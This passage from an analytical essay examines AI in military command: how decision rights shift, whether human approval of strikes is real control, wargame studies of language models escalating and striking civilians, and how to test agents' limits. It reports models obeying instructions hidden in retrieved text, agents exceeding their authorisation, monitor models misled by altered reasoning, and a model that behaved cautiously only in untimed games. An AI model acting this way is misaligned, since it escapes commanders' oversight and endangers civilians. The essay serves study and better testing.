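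Another system proposes new tasks for units. It suggests moving a maintenance unit between support areas and, an hour before the attack, taking away the unit that screens the main force. A tester could class both as reassignments and examine only the harmless one. Richard and colleagues write that the system exercises whatever authority its tools enable, whether or not a commander has authorised it. But whoever connected those tools in that sense granted the authority, and that person may be a technician with no role in command.

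The effect is harder to notice when an agent reorders priorities across several headquarters. This is control, since it adjusts the plan without changing the aim. The system might reorder them because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the output would look the same either way. Lower headquarters would then give their units new tasks to match. Plans can also vary by chance, so two staffs could give the same system the same problem and receive different options, even though neither staff made a mistake and nobody chose the difference.

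In the planning scenario of Richard and colleagues, separate AI agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Their plans may each be sound but assume different positions and timings for the same forces. If officers had prepared the three plans, they would probably have found the conflict when they talked to each other.

Seeking out information gives an agent influence, which habit may later turn into a decision right. Junior analysts have always chosen what to read without commanding anyone as a result. The definition that Alberts and Hayes use requires that others accept a source as authoritative. If an officer reviews and changes the agent's list of sources every morning, the agent has influence but no decision right. Once the staff stop checking and treat the list as settled, the agent has become authoritative through practice, which is one of the grounds the definition allows.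 Richard and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that seeking out information confers decision rights.

This makes their claim easier to test. A headquarters could record how often officers add a source the agent left out, ask for an option it did not draft or call another unit directly. If these figures fell steadily after the headquarters introduced an agent, decision rights would probably be moving, even if the organisation chart stayed the same. But they could also fall because the agent had become very good at finding what officers wanted, so the headquarters would need people to repeat some searches independently. Nobody has published such a study of a military staff.

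Human staffs also draft orders in the commander's name, often on specialist matters that the commander knows little about. Alberts and Hayes observe that staff officers who do this have a serious responsibility to understand the guidance from above. An agent can draft the same order but cannot bear that responsibility, so an officer would have to answer for its choices. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed machines than in teams where machines directed humans. An agent that selects the sources gives no visible orders, so officers may be less alert to its influence and less likely to resist it.

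Some technical limits could help. The methods that Richard and colleagues review include rules that block certain actions without prior authorisation and records of who delegated what to whom. The rules act on what an agent tries to do, so they would stop an unauthorised order to move a unit, but they have nothing to block when an agent never consults a particular source.

### China, Russia, NATO and Ukraine

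Most of these arguments come from Western writers, and Richard and colleagues draw their evidence on testing from US, British and NATO documents. Other armed forces start from different positions on the three dimensions.

In China, commanders share responsibility for major military decisions with party committees and political officers. The military press has complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand a superior's intent or make operational decisions. Both the party system and this distrust of officers favour central direction. Yet Chinese doctrine also calls for decisions at machine speed. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and military writers expect AI to speed up decisions. There is much less public evidence that such systems have been fielded. It consists largely of procurement notices,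 exercise reports and state media accounts, which seldom establish what a headquarters relies on in operations.

Outside analysts often infer that leaders who distrust their subordinates will use AI to supervise them more closely or to replace their judgment. That is plausible, but a party committee cannot deliberate at machine speed, so leaders who want that speed must let officers or software act before considering the case themselves. The leaders might trust software more than a colonel because it has no ambitions, or less because political officers have no good way to vet it. Alberts and Hayes think central direction suits familiar problems, so it could suit a long-rehearsed campaign. They also warn that a force may wrongly believe it understands the problem, as France did in the late 1930s when it built its defences for an attack that Germany did not make.

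Russia inherited a Soviet tradition of central direction and an interest in automating it. Alberts and Hayes cite a 1972 Soviet book on algorithms and automation in decision-making. The Russian defence ministry says its Svod system combines reconnaissance from several sources and uses AI to help tactical commanders assess options. This official description does not show how many units depend on Svod or how often commanders follow it. A battalion commander with a better picture of the battlefield needs fewer instructions, but a superior who sees the same picture can send more. Closer supervision is the likelier result given Russian tradition, though this is an inference from history rather than from evidence of Svod in use.

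Soviet planners also pursued what they called reflexive control, shaping what an opponent knows so that he chooses what you want. Agents that search for their own information offer a new way to do this. Richard and colleagues describe research in which language models treated instructions hidden in retrieved text as commands. An enemy who planted such text where a staff agent would find it could gain some of the decision rights the agent had taken from the staff.

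NATO's published doctrine is mission command, and its operations command bought a version of Maven in 2025. The purchase need not conflict with the doctrine, because a shared picture can support delegation, but Richard and colleagues see a particular risk for coalitions. When a country connects its national AI system to a coalition one, the connection changes who exchanges information with whom, possibly without a decision by any national authority. It also blurs the boundary between countries' responsibilities. The partners may understand the situation better while each government finds it harder to oversee its own part. This risk too comes from a scenario, not from a record of NATO operations.

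Ukraine has been moving from Soviet methods towards NATO's, and now mixes the two. It has formally adopted much of the alliance's approach to command, but soldiers and outside observers have often complained of detailed orders from senior headquarters. Its Delta system, which grew partly out of volunteer work, gives units a shared map with drone video and reports of enemy positions. Many drone teams find and attack targets with considerable freedom. The network may have moved some authority down to them, but the government also influences their choice of targets through a scheme that awards drone units points for confirmed hits, which they exchange for equipment. Officials decide how many points each kind of target is worth, and by raising the value of one kind they can change what crews along the whole front look for without giving any of them an order.

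## When a human approval amounts to control

Armed forces usually answer concerns about such shifts by pointing to the person who approves each strike. The approval identifies someone who can be held responsible, but it shows control only if that person could have discovered that a target was wrong and would then have refused to approve the strike.

### Conditions for a real decision

A human approval amounts to control only if five conditions hold. The reviewer needs enough time to examine the nomination. He needs some information from outside the system that produced it, since otherwise he can check only whether the file is internally consistent. He must be competent, which includes knowing what the software does not check. He must have the power to refuse, and he must not suffer for refusing.

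In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) quotes a similar list from the scholar Elke Schwarz. It covers information about the target, the system and the context, as well as training, testing and the chance to intervene in time. It doesn't cover what happens to an officer who refuses. Even without a reprimand, extra work can discourage refusal. If approving takes one click while refusing takes a written justification and a call to an impatient superior, a tired officer will probably approve more often.

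Psychological biases could lead officers to approve too readily or refuse too readily. Wood and colleagues warn that decision-support systems may aggravate action bias, a preference for doing something over doing nothing. But people also tend to blame a harmful failure to act less than a harmful act, which should make officers readier to refuse. Which bias is stronger probably depends on the headquarters. Where leaders have demanded an overwhelming assault, superiors will notice a missed target before any other failure.

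### What review can catch

Suppose software nominates 40 targets an hour and four officers split the review equally, so each has six minutes per target. If 5 percent of 1,000 nominations are wrong and the officers catch half the errors, they approve 25 wrong targets. Even if they never refuse a good target, about one in 39 of the targets they approve is wrong.

A second reviewer who catches half of what the first one missed would cut the 25 errors to 12 or 13. But this works only if the two reviewers tend to miss different things. If both rely on the same outdated record, they will miss the same errors and all 25 bad targets will still pass.

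Better software also changes the reviewer's job. If only 1 percent of nominations are wrong, an officer who handles ten an hour sees an error about once every ten hours, instead of every two, and may well stop looking. Lyell and Coiera, who reviewed research on automation bias in 2016, reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose the reviewers' catch rate falls from a half to a tenth. In 1,000 nominations, nine bad targets then pass instead of 25, but nearly all the protection now comes from the software's accuracy, because the reviewers stop only one error.

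These figures are invented, but a headquarters could measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by adding target nominations it knows to be false to the queue. Airport security tests its screeners this way with fake images of weapons. Without such a measurement, a commander may know that people review every target but not how many errors the review stops.

### Experiments on automation bias

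In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested how future officers respond to advice from an algorithm. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Giving up a right answer because the algorithm's advice was wrong shows automation bias, while keeping a wrong answer when its advice was right shows algorithm aversion, an undue distrust of automated advice.

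In theory, officers might show more automation bias than the public because they expect fast wars and know their own limits, or less because they train for high-stakes decisions. The West Point cadets were less prone to distorted judgment than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Kahn and colleagues credit military education and exposure to AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. People who choose West Point may differ from their peers before any training begins.

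The survey also differed greatly from work in a targeting cell. Of the 529 cadets invited, 45 percent completed it, for a small bonus in a course, and the median time was 12 minutes. More importantly, participants formed their own view before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst who confirms Maven's yellow boxes sees the machine's answer first and may lack that independent judgment. The experiment is evidence that cadets can resist bad advice when they already have an opinion, but it is weaker evidence of how they would work through a ranked list.

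The public sample came from an earlier experiment in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge showed automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short course, such as the eight-hour one the Army has planned for Maven operators, could turn distrust into overconfidence. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

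Lushenko studied a more senior group, surveying officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an imagined system at once to find how much each one matters. Officers trusted AI in strategic decisions more when it served non-lethal purposes, was precise, left some human control and was under international oversight. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that soldiers defer uncritically to machines.

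That goes somewhat beyond what he measured. He defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. An officer who chooses carefully which systems to trust can still miss a bad recommendation from one of them. According to the finding on human control, officers trust a system more when a person supervises it, but that person may check it less because he trusts it too.

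Other research finds that people trust algorithms too little. In *AI for Military Support*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) quotes a study that found strong aversion to algorithms, especially where a strike could cause high collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced this aversion and led people to evaluate them more thoughtfully. This counts against the common claim that people will approve whatever a machine proposes. But an explanation would be just as clear if the record behind it were false, and it might make the recommendation more persuasive.

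The experiments do not show that officers are generally gullible. They mostly examine single choices made without an enemy, a deadline or a long queue, so they provide little evidence about the first of the five conditions.

### The Vincennes and the Patriots

In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, because the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. But according to the US Navy's inquiry, the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. They may have misread the data without distrusting the system.

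During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had mistaken the friendly aircraft for missiles, and the crews relied on it. A rule to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner but would not have saved these aircraft. In both cases, the crews lacked the time and a good independent source to tell whether the machine was right.

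### Review times in Gaza

The best-known figure for review time is about 20 seconds per target. It comes from an Israeli intelligence officer who said he spent that long at one stage reviewing targets from Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. He was one of six unnamed officers whose accounts were published in April 2024 by the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. According to the accounts, reviewers mainly checked that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases. Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, so that rate would mean up to about 3,700 errors.

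At 20 seconds each, one officer could process 180 names an hour. Both the speed and the check itself were problems. Checking a target's sex would catch a woman listed by mistake but not a civilian man, so having more officers do the same check would have added little.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the criteria in international law and its own directives. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. They see Israel's use of Lavender as reflecting the level of confidence its commanders had accepted.

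Under that explanation, the decision is made earlier. If commanders accept a confidence level for a whole class of targets, they have decided how many mistakes they will tolerate before any reviewer opens a file. They have the authority to do this, subject to the law. But the reviewer would then mostly be applying their decision, and it would be misleading to say the reviewer is in control.

### The Iran war

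There were more than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, an average of about one target every 86 seconds, or 42 an hour. That is close to the invented rate above, but the time spent on review can't be worked out from it, because staffs had prepared targets before the war began. Officials described how Maven sped up the list-making but gave no figure for how long a lawyer or commander then looked at each target.

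Reporting establishes that AI had a substantial role. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, cites a Washington Post report from March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets. It also notes that no available report establishes that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. It is unclear whether an AI model or an ordinary database query moved the Minab site up the list, or whether staff would have chosen the site without Maven. The site had been in US records as a Revolutionary Guard facility for years, and the Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list.

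The five conditions help distinguish the things that went wrong. Independent information was easy to get. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally all taken part in approving a target. Nobody has said publicly whether any of them looked at a recent image of this target. If they all took its classification from the same record, the many stages of approval amounted to one check.

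Competence also failed, in that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. The investigators could not explain why. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told the Los Angeles Times that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract. An officer who believes the software has already checked for outdated intelligence will sensibly spend his few minutes on something else.

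The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams could have supplied both information and time. Their work includes mapping the civilians around a target and developing less risky ways to strike it. Hegseth's cuts reduced several of these teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people in all. Review by such a team had become routine but was never mandatory. Officials said commanders' staffs also chose not to involve the team in planning. The cuts and the choice to plan without the team were both human decisions about how much checking would support an approval.

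Commanders plainly had the power to refuse. No published account shows whether anyone refused a target in those days or what consequences they would have faced for refusing. This matters because the accounts of Minab conflict. If senior commanders overrode a warning about the school's record, as CNN's sources say they did with some targets, they made a real decision with both the information and the power to stop the strike, and they should answer for it. If the approvers never saw a warning, they had formal authority over a choice that the record had largely determined, and responsibility also extends to the people who designed and shortened the process.

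The Pentagon's own report could settle this, but officials plan to withhold it until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completing it. Officials have said for months that the investigation is nearly complete, but the Pentagon says it is still under way, so the 30 days might not start soon.

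In September 2026, United Nations investigators found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this failure went beyond negligence. They saw reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on their findings. The investigators' test was verification, so a record showing that a commander approved the strike would not satisfy it.

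### The approval button

Admiral Cooper has given an assurance that humans make the final decisions, but it doesn't specify how long they have to decide or what they can see. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that doesn't specify either.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission took up the point in Congress on 16 September 2026, at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Oliverio reported that witnesses argued an approval button does not prove that a person controls the decision. The argument is sound, but the hearing could not show how often approval fails in practice. The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reported that a week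 later Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, possibly leading to faulty operations.

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* stresses the way people hand over their judgment to military AI, and calls it a myth that the main risks lie in the technology itself. Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute automation bias to human error, unless procedures instruct operators to follow recommendations without thinking. That exception may be broader than it sounds, because a headquarters that allows 20 seconds for a check that needs ten minutes makes reviewers defer even without a written instruction. Training the reviewers will not fix this, because their superiors set the deadline.

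### Writing the limits beforehand

Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University, think control has to begin earlier. In *Losing the Loop* (2026), they argue that a system that ranks and frames information constrains human judgment before anyone asks for approval. Like Hepworth and colleagues, they think approving every step would be too slow. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published by Breaking Defense, they propose building the commander's intent and limits into the software in advance, so that every automated choice would fall within bounds people had set.

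They describe the method with a model borrowed from signal processing. An agent's behaviour is a spectrum, *A*(*f*). Low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and high frequencies for quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, *W*(*f*), strengthens or weakens each part, much as an equaliser adjusts the bass and treble in music. In its simplest form, the resulting behaviour would be

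*S*(*f*) = *W*(*f*) × *A*(*f*)

For example, if *W* is 1 at low frequencies and 0.2 at high ones, an agent would keep to its assigned task and mostly ignore a fleeting opportunity. Annett and Giordano would add fuzzy logic, which works with degrees instead of yes or no, so that control could shift gradually between person and machine as confidence and risk change.

The model is still closer to a metaphor than a design. The paper does not explain how to measure the frequency of a decision or turn an order to protect civilians into a weight, and it reports no trial of the idea. It also defines *S*(*f*) as the system's actual behaviour in the text but as supervisory constraints in the caption to its diagram. According to the same caption, influence moves from supervision to autonomous response as conditions become more dynamic. That would weaken the limits the commander set just when events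 depart from the plan. Degrees of control also fit badly with military justice, which must establish whether a particular officer gave an order.

Minab is a harder test of the principle. A limit that forbade strikes on schools would not have stopped the missiles, because the target's record listed a Guard facility. They would probably have been stopped by a limit that held back any target whose record nobody had checked against recent imagery. After the strike, Palantir reportedly added a similar check to Maven for inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence. But somebody has to recognize the danger of stale records before setting such a limit, and in this case that apparently happened only after the strike.

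Limits can also work with approval. The second part of Annett and Giordano's April essay combines the two, calling for mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds of escalation, as well as transparent outputs and decision logs that others can audit. In the earlier example of 1,000 nominations, 50 of them wrong, the reviewers have six minutes for each, or 6,000 minutes in total. If 300 of the nominations rest on old records and contain 40 of the errors, a limit that sends only those 300 to the reviewers gives them 20 minutes for each. If they then catch 80 percent of the errors they see, they stop 32, and 18 bad targets pass instead of 25.

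The result depends on where the errors are. If the old records contained only 25 of the 50 errors, the reviewers would catch 20 and miss 5, and the other 25 would pass without review. In total, 30 bad targets would be approved, which is worse than giving every nomination six minutes. Whoever chooses the limit needs evidence about which kinds of nomination go wrong. A commander who chooses it himself with that evidence could have more control than one who approves 1,000 targets individually. If an engineer chooses it without telling him, control moves to the engineer, as it did with the ranking weight.

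Annett and Giordano acknowledge much of this. They write that authority shifts to "the design and calibration of decision environments", and that command must include responsibility for them. Yet in the April essay they warn that moving authority into design spreads it among designers, commanders and operators, and makes the system's actions harder to attribute. Under their definition, human involvement is meaningful if people can understand, challenge or override outputs, either at the point of decision or "through upstream design authority". A system could meet that definition even if nobody with command authority could stop a particular strike.

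The proposal can restore control only if the commander makes a real decision when he approves the limits. Staff can find time for this work before an operation, but judging the limits competently is harder, because the commander has to foresee how a rule will work across thousands of cases he has not seen. He would need trial runs on past targets, including known mistakes, and someone other than the supplier to explain the results. He would also need to be able to reject the limits without being blamed for delaying the system.

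## How language models behave when given command decisions

A commander who approves limits for an AI system in advance has to judge how it will behave in cases he has not seen. Researchers have gathered some evidence about large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, by putting them in charge of imaginary countries and recording their decisions.

A model's advice matters to authority even when a person makes the final choice. Suppose one in 20 of the options a model drafts is a withdrawal, and the commander sees three options at a time. He will see a withdrawal about one time in seven. The rest of the time, he can only choose between ways of carrying on, unless he or his staff come up with the idea of withdrawing. A commander who works from a model's options therefore inherits its tendencies, which may differ from his own or his government's.

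*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project already under way in which language models draft operational plans and orders and test courses of action in automated wargames. Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril are among the companies involved, and the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe are due to use it first.

### Escalation in simulated crises

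*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) set the pattern for later experiments. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), a single model played all eight countries in a 14-day crisis and chose from 27 actions, the most extreme of them nuclear. The crisis began with an invasion, a cyberattack or a neutral situation, and Rivera and colleagues ran each simulation ten times. All five models escalated early, sometimes suddenly and without a predictable pattern, and none de-escalated during a simulation. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one whose developer had not adjusted it using human ratings of its answers.

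In a 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a scenario involving a crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that they found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. A commander who replaced the experts' advice with a model's would have received more aggressive recommendations, though the experts were not necessarily right.

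Payne, a scholar at King's College London, ran 21 games in which newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

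At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but the simulation sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one to imitate an accident, and this turned two of GPT-5.2's moves, a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, into all-out war. The nuclear moves seldom worked as threats, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of them.

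Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose any of them in any game. Even when losing, the models at most reduced the violence. A leader who relied on one of these models for options in such a crisis would probably have had to think of a concession without its help.

GPT-5.2 also behaved differently when the game had a deadline. In open-ended games, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against the other models. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, and won six of eight against the others. A tester who tried only the open-ended games might have approved it as a cautious adviser. Payne suspects that training with human raters gave the model a high threshold for escalation instead of a fixed limit, though he cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI. He also acknowledges that the games with deadlines had different storylines,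 which may explain part of the change.

The roles probably affected the models' behavior too. Payne's prompts described one side's leader as unpredictable, and one scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Every game also produced a winner. A model told to keep a population alive might have conceded something.

### Strikes on civilians

Drinkall adapted the method of Rivera and colleagues to study targeting. In each simulation, six countries, all run by the same model, fought an air conflict over 14 turns, and each country could take three actions per turn from a list of 30. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

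He counted strikes on five civilian targets and on five dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Attacking a dual-use target can be lawful if the attacker weighs the harm properly. He also gave each of the ten targets a casualty score, which is the average civilian toll of three similar attacks in the past decade. A bridge scores 5, a railway station 30 and a hospital 210.

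| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Average casualty score per strike, turns 1–4 | Average casualty score per strike, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

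A simulation allowed up to 252 actions, and civilian strikes were a small share of them even for LLaMA-3.1, at somewhat over 1 percent. But the target list explicitly included a refugee camp and a civilian hospital, so the models could not have mistaken a school for a military compound, as happened at Minab. Each target's casualty score was fixed, so the rising averages mean that the models shifted to deadlier targets as the conflict went on.

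The region made little difference to civilian strikes but had some effect on dual-use strikes, which Gemini-2.5 chose 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. The choice of model mattered more, and Drinkall concludes that a military buyer who picks a model is also choosing a level of legal and moral risk. His data support this for LLaMA-3.1, which was more likely than GPT-4o or Gemini-2.5 to strike at least one civilian target. They don't reliably separate the other two models.

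### Advice that changes with the question

A commander also needs to know whether a model would give the same advice if asked again. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* with eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. International relations experts wrote 151 short scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 9,514 prompts by varying the country the model advised and adding sentences about the pressure it was under. They gave every prompt to every model five times and collected about 380,000 responses.

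In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The share of recommendations to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini had the highest rate of recommending no escalation, at 58 percent, but also the highest rate of recommending nuclear use, at 1.9 percent, which a buyer would miss by looking only at its most common answer.

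All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On about a third of the prompts, no answer appeared more than three times. If a model's answers split three to two, two staffs who each ask once will get conflicting advice about half the time. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options before each run, so some of the disagreement may come from the order of the options, which should not affect a recommendation either.

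The models' choices also varied with the country they advised. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. In an earlier benchmark that Elbaum and Panter describe, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. The two tests used different questions, so the results may be compatible. A weaker state might also have good reason to threaten earlier, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot judge this with their design. Four of the seven researchers work for Scale AI, which is helping to build Thunderforge, but the team has released the prompts and responses for others to check.

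Elbaum and Panter think such findings have caused too much alarm. They repeated the neutral version of the wargame by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B, and changed one thing at a time. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Telling the model to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 percent, and nuclear actions disappeared. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

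The experiment shows that a careful user can restrain a model with an extra instruction of fewer than 50 words, so the advice depends heavily on who writes the prompt. But when Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and raising a nuclear strike as an option, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often. An officer can therefore change the advice by editing a prompt, just as an engineer can change a ranked list by adjusting a weight, and the commander may not hear of either change.

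Another drawback of lowering the temperature is that it makes the model's most likely answer even more likely, so a model that recommends a strike in 60 percent of runs at a high setting may recommend it in nearly every run at a low one. Elbaum and Panter also note that their score measures escalation but not whether a country achieved its aims, so milder advice is not always better.

### How far the results apply to a headquarters

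None of these experiments closely resembles staff work. The models chose from fixed lists, knew only a short description of the crisis and had no officers to argue with. Drinkall accepts that his list may have encouraged aggression, because half the options were strikes. The choice of options explains Payne's results less well, because his models could make eight kinds of concession and never made any.

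The lack of real stakes is a weaker objection, because human wargames have none either and armed forces still learn from them. It does make a comparison with human players more important, and among these studies only the one by Lamparth and colleagues provides it. LLaMA-3.1, with 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, did worse than Gemini-2.5, but without that comparison it is unclear whether it did worse than a human staff would have with the same list.

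Developers have also released successors to most of these models, and armed forces may use versions retrained for military work. Drinkall thinks it plausible that the tendencies would survive retraining, but he did not test this. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence of how the system a particular command receives will behave.

The more general findings are better supported, because researchers using different methods reached them with several generations of models. Different models give different advice on the same case, and a model's advice can change with the wording of the prompt or from one run to the next. Whoever selects the model or writes its prompt therefore affects which options the commander sees. A good result under one wording is also weak evidence of how a model will behave under another, as GPT-5.2's games with and without deadlines suggest.

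A headquarters could allow for this by asking several models each important question more than once, in different words, and treating disagreement as a reason to slow down. Agreement would be less informative because, as Richard and colleagues warn, agents built on one or two underlying models can fail together for the same reason.

### Testing whether an agent keeps to its orders

A model that only advises can mislead a commander, but an agent with tools can also do things he never authorised. Developers reported in 2026 that some of their agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do. Richard and colleagues see developers' recent failures in evaluating their own models as a symptom of testing that is still largely improvised. Their August 2026 paper reviews 240 documented testing practices to examine how armed forces could test agents in command systems.

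What engineers call an assurance case consists of a claim about a system, some evidence, and an argument for why evidence from a test supports a claim about the system in service. Agents mostly weaken the argument, because even if the evidence is sound, the agent in the field may have different memories, tools and sources from the one tested.

Richard and colleagues use their distinction between command and control to find the limits of an agent's authorisation. Approving an agent for service counts as command, and any change the agent later makes to its starting conditions counts as control. Testers can use the distinction to decide where to look, but not to determine which changes are allowed, since a commander may permit some kinds of control and forbid others. The commander has to specify which are allowed, but people who give agents broad goals often leave the limits vague.

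The next step is to write the limits down as a mission envelope, which states the agent's role, the conditions it may work in and the restrictions on it. The idea comes from self-driving cars, whose makers specify the roads, weather and speeds that a car can handle and then test it in a sample of those conditions. The envelope for a brigade's supply agent might let it propose any change to the plan and send orders to supply trucks but not to combat units.

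Engineers then turn the most important limits into rules that a program can check. One rule might require an officer to approve any order that moves a unit protecting the main force. The program checks the model's output before it becomes an instruction to another system, and can block an order that breaks a rule. In one design, engineers prove mathematically before deployment that the rules are sound, and each action then needs only a quick check against them.

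The checker is much firmer than a written request to respect the chain of command. But it needs accurate data on which units are protecting the main force. If a commander radios a truck company to block a road and nobody updates the database, the checker will still treat the company as a supply unit.

Testers also have to examine whole runs, including which sources the agent consulted, which tools it used and what it passed to other agents. One agent may ask for approval and then send an order, while another sends the order and asks afterwards. Only the first stayed within its authority, but both finish with the same plan and the same signature, so testers need a rule that checks the sequence of events to tell them apart.

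Testers can measure how much an agent's behaviour normally varies by running it repeatedly with the same model version, tools and starting memory. They need this baseline to tell a real change from chance. To find the cause of a change, they can alter the contents of the agent's memory while keeping everything else the same, and compare the results with those from a copy that has no memory.

Finally, testers have to examine the assembled system. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time by combining two models, but less than 3 percent of the time using either model alone. When a new agent joins a headquarters network, the whole group of agents therefore needs approval again, even if the new agent has passed its own tests.

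### What a passed test leaves open

The number of test runs required is itself a problem. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent breaks its limits in fewer than one run in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 runs without a breach. At a rate of one breach per 1,000 runs, a headquarters that used the agent 100 times a day would still average one breach every ten days. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that the agent stays the same. An agent that remembers earlier tasks meets neither condition, so the result becomes less reliable the longer the agent is in use.

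People cannot read thousands of complete runs, so testers may use another language model to judge them. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judging models' false-positive rates by up to 90 percent. They consider such models better suited to sorting runs for closer inspection than to certifying an agent.

Engineers can use formal rules to prove that an agent will not order a certain unit to move, but an aim such as "keep the enemy off balance" is too vague for a proof. The comparison with self-driving cars also fails in war, because an enemy, unlike bad weather, will look for conditions that the testers left out.

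Many of the newer methods come from preprints and have not been validated in command systems, although classified programmes may have solved some of the problems. Richard and colleagues also do not examine whether an officer can supervise an agent effectively, because that requires experiments with people and a stable measure of the agent's behaviour to compare them against.

An authority outside the test organisation must decide whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable. Richard and colleagues recommend attaching expiry conditions to the evidence and naming someone responsible for any questions that testing leaves unresolved. The approval would then need review when the agent's tools, partners or behaviour changed, even if its software had not changed.

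## Uncrewed submarines beyond the reach of orders

When a headquarters finds that an AI agent has exceeded its limits, someone can shut it down. But the operators of an uncrewed submarine may be unable to reach it for hours or days after they realise something is wrong, mainly because seawater conducts electricity and therefore absorbs radio waves.

### Radio and sound under water

A radio wave loses strength exponentially as it passes into a conductor. Its amplitude falls to about 37 percent of the surface value at a depth that physicists call the skin depth:

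δ = √(2/(ωμσ))

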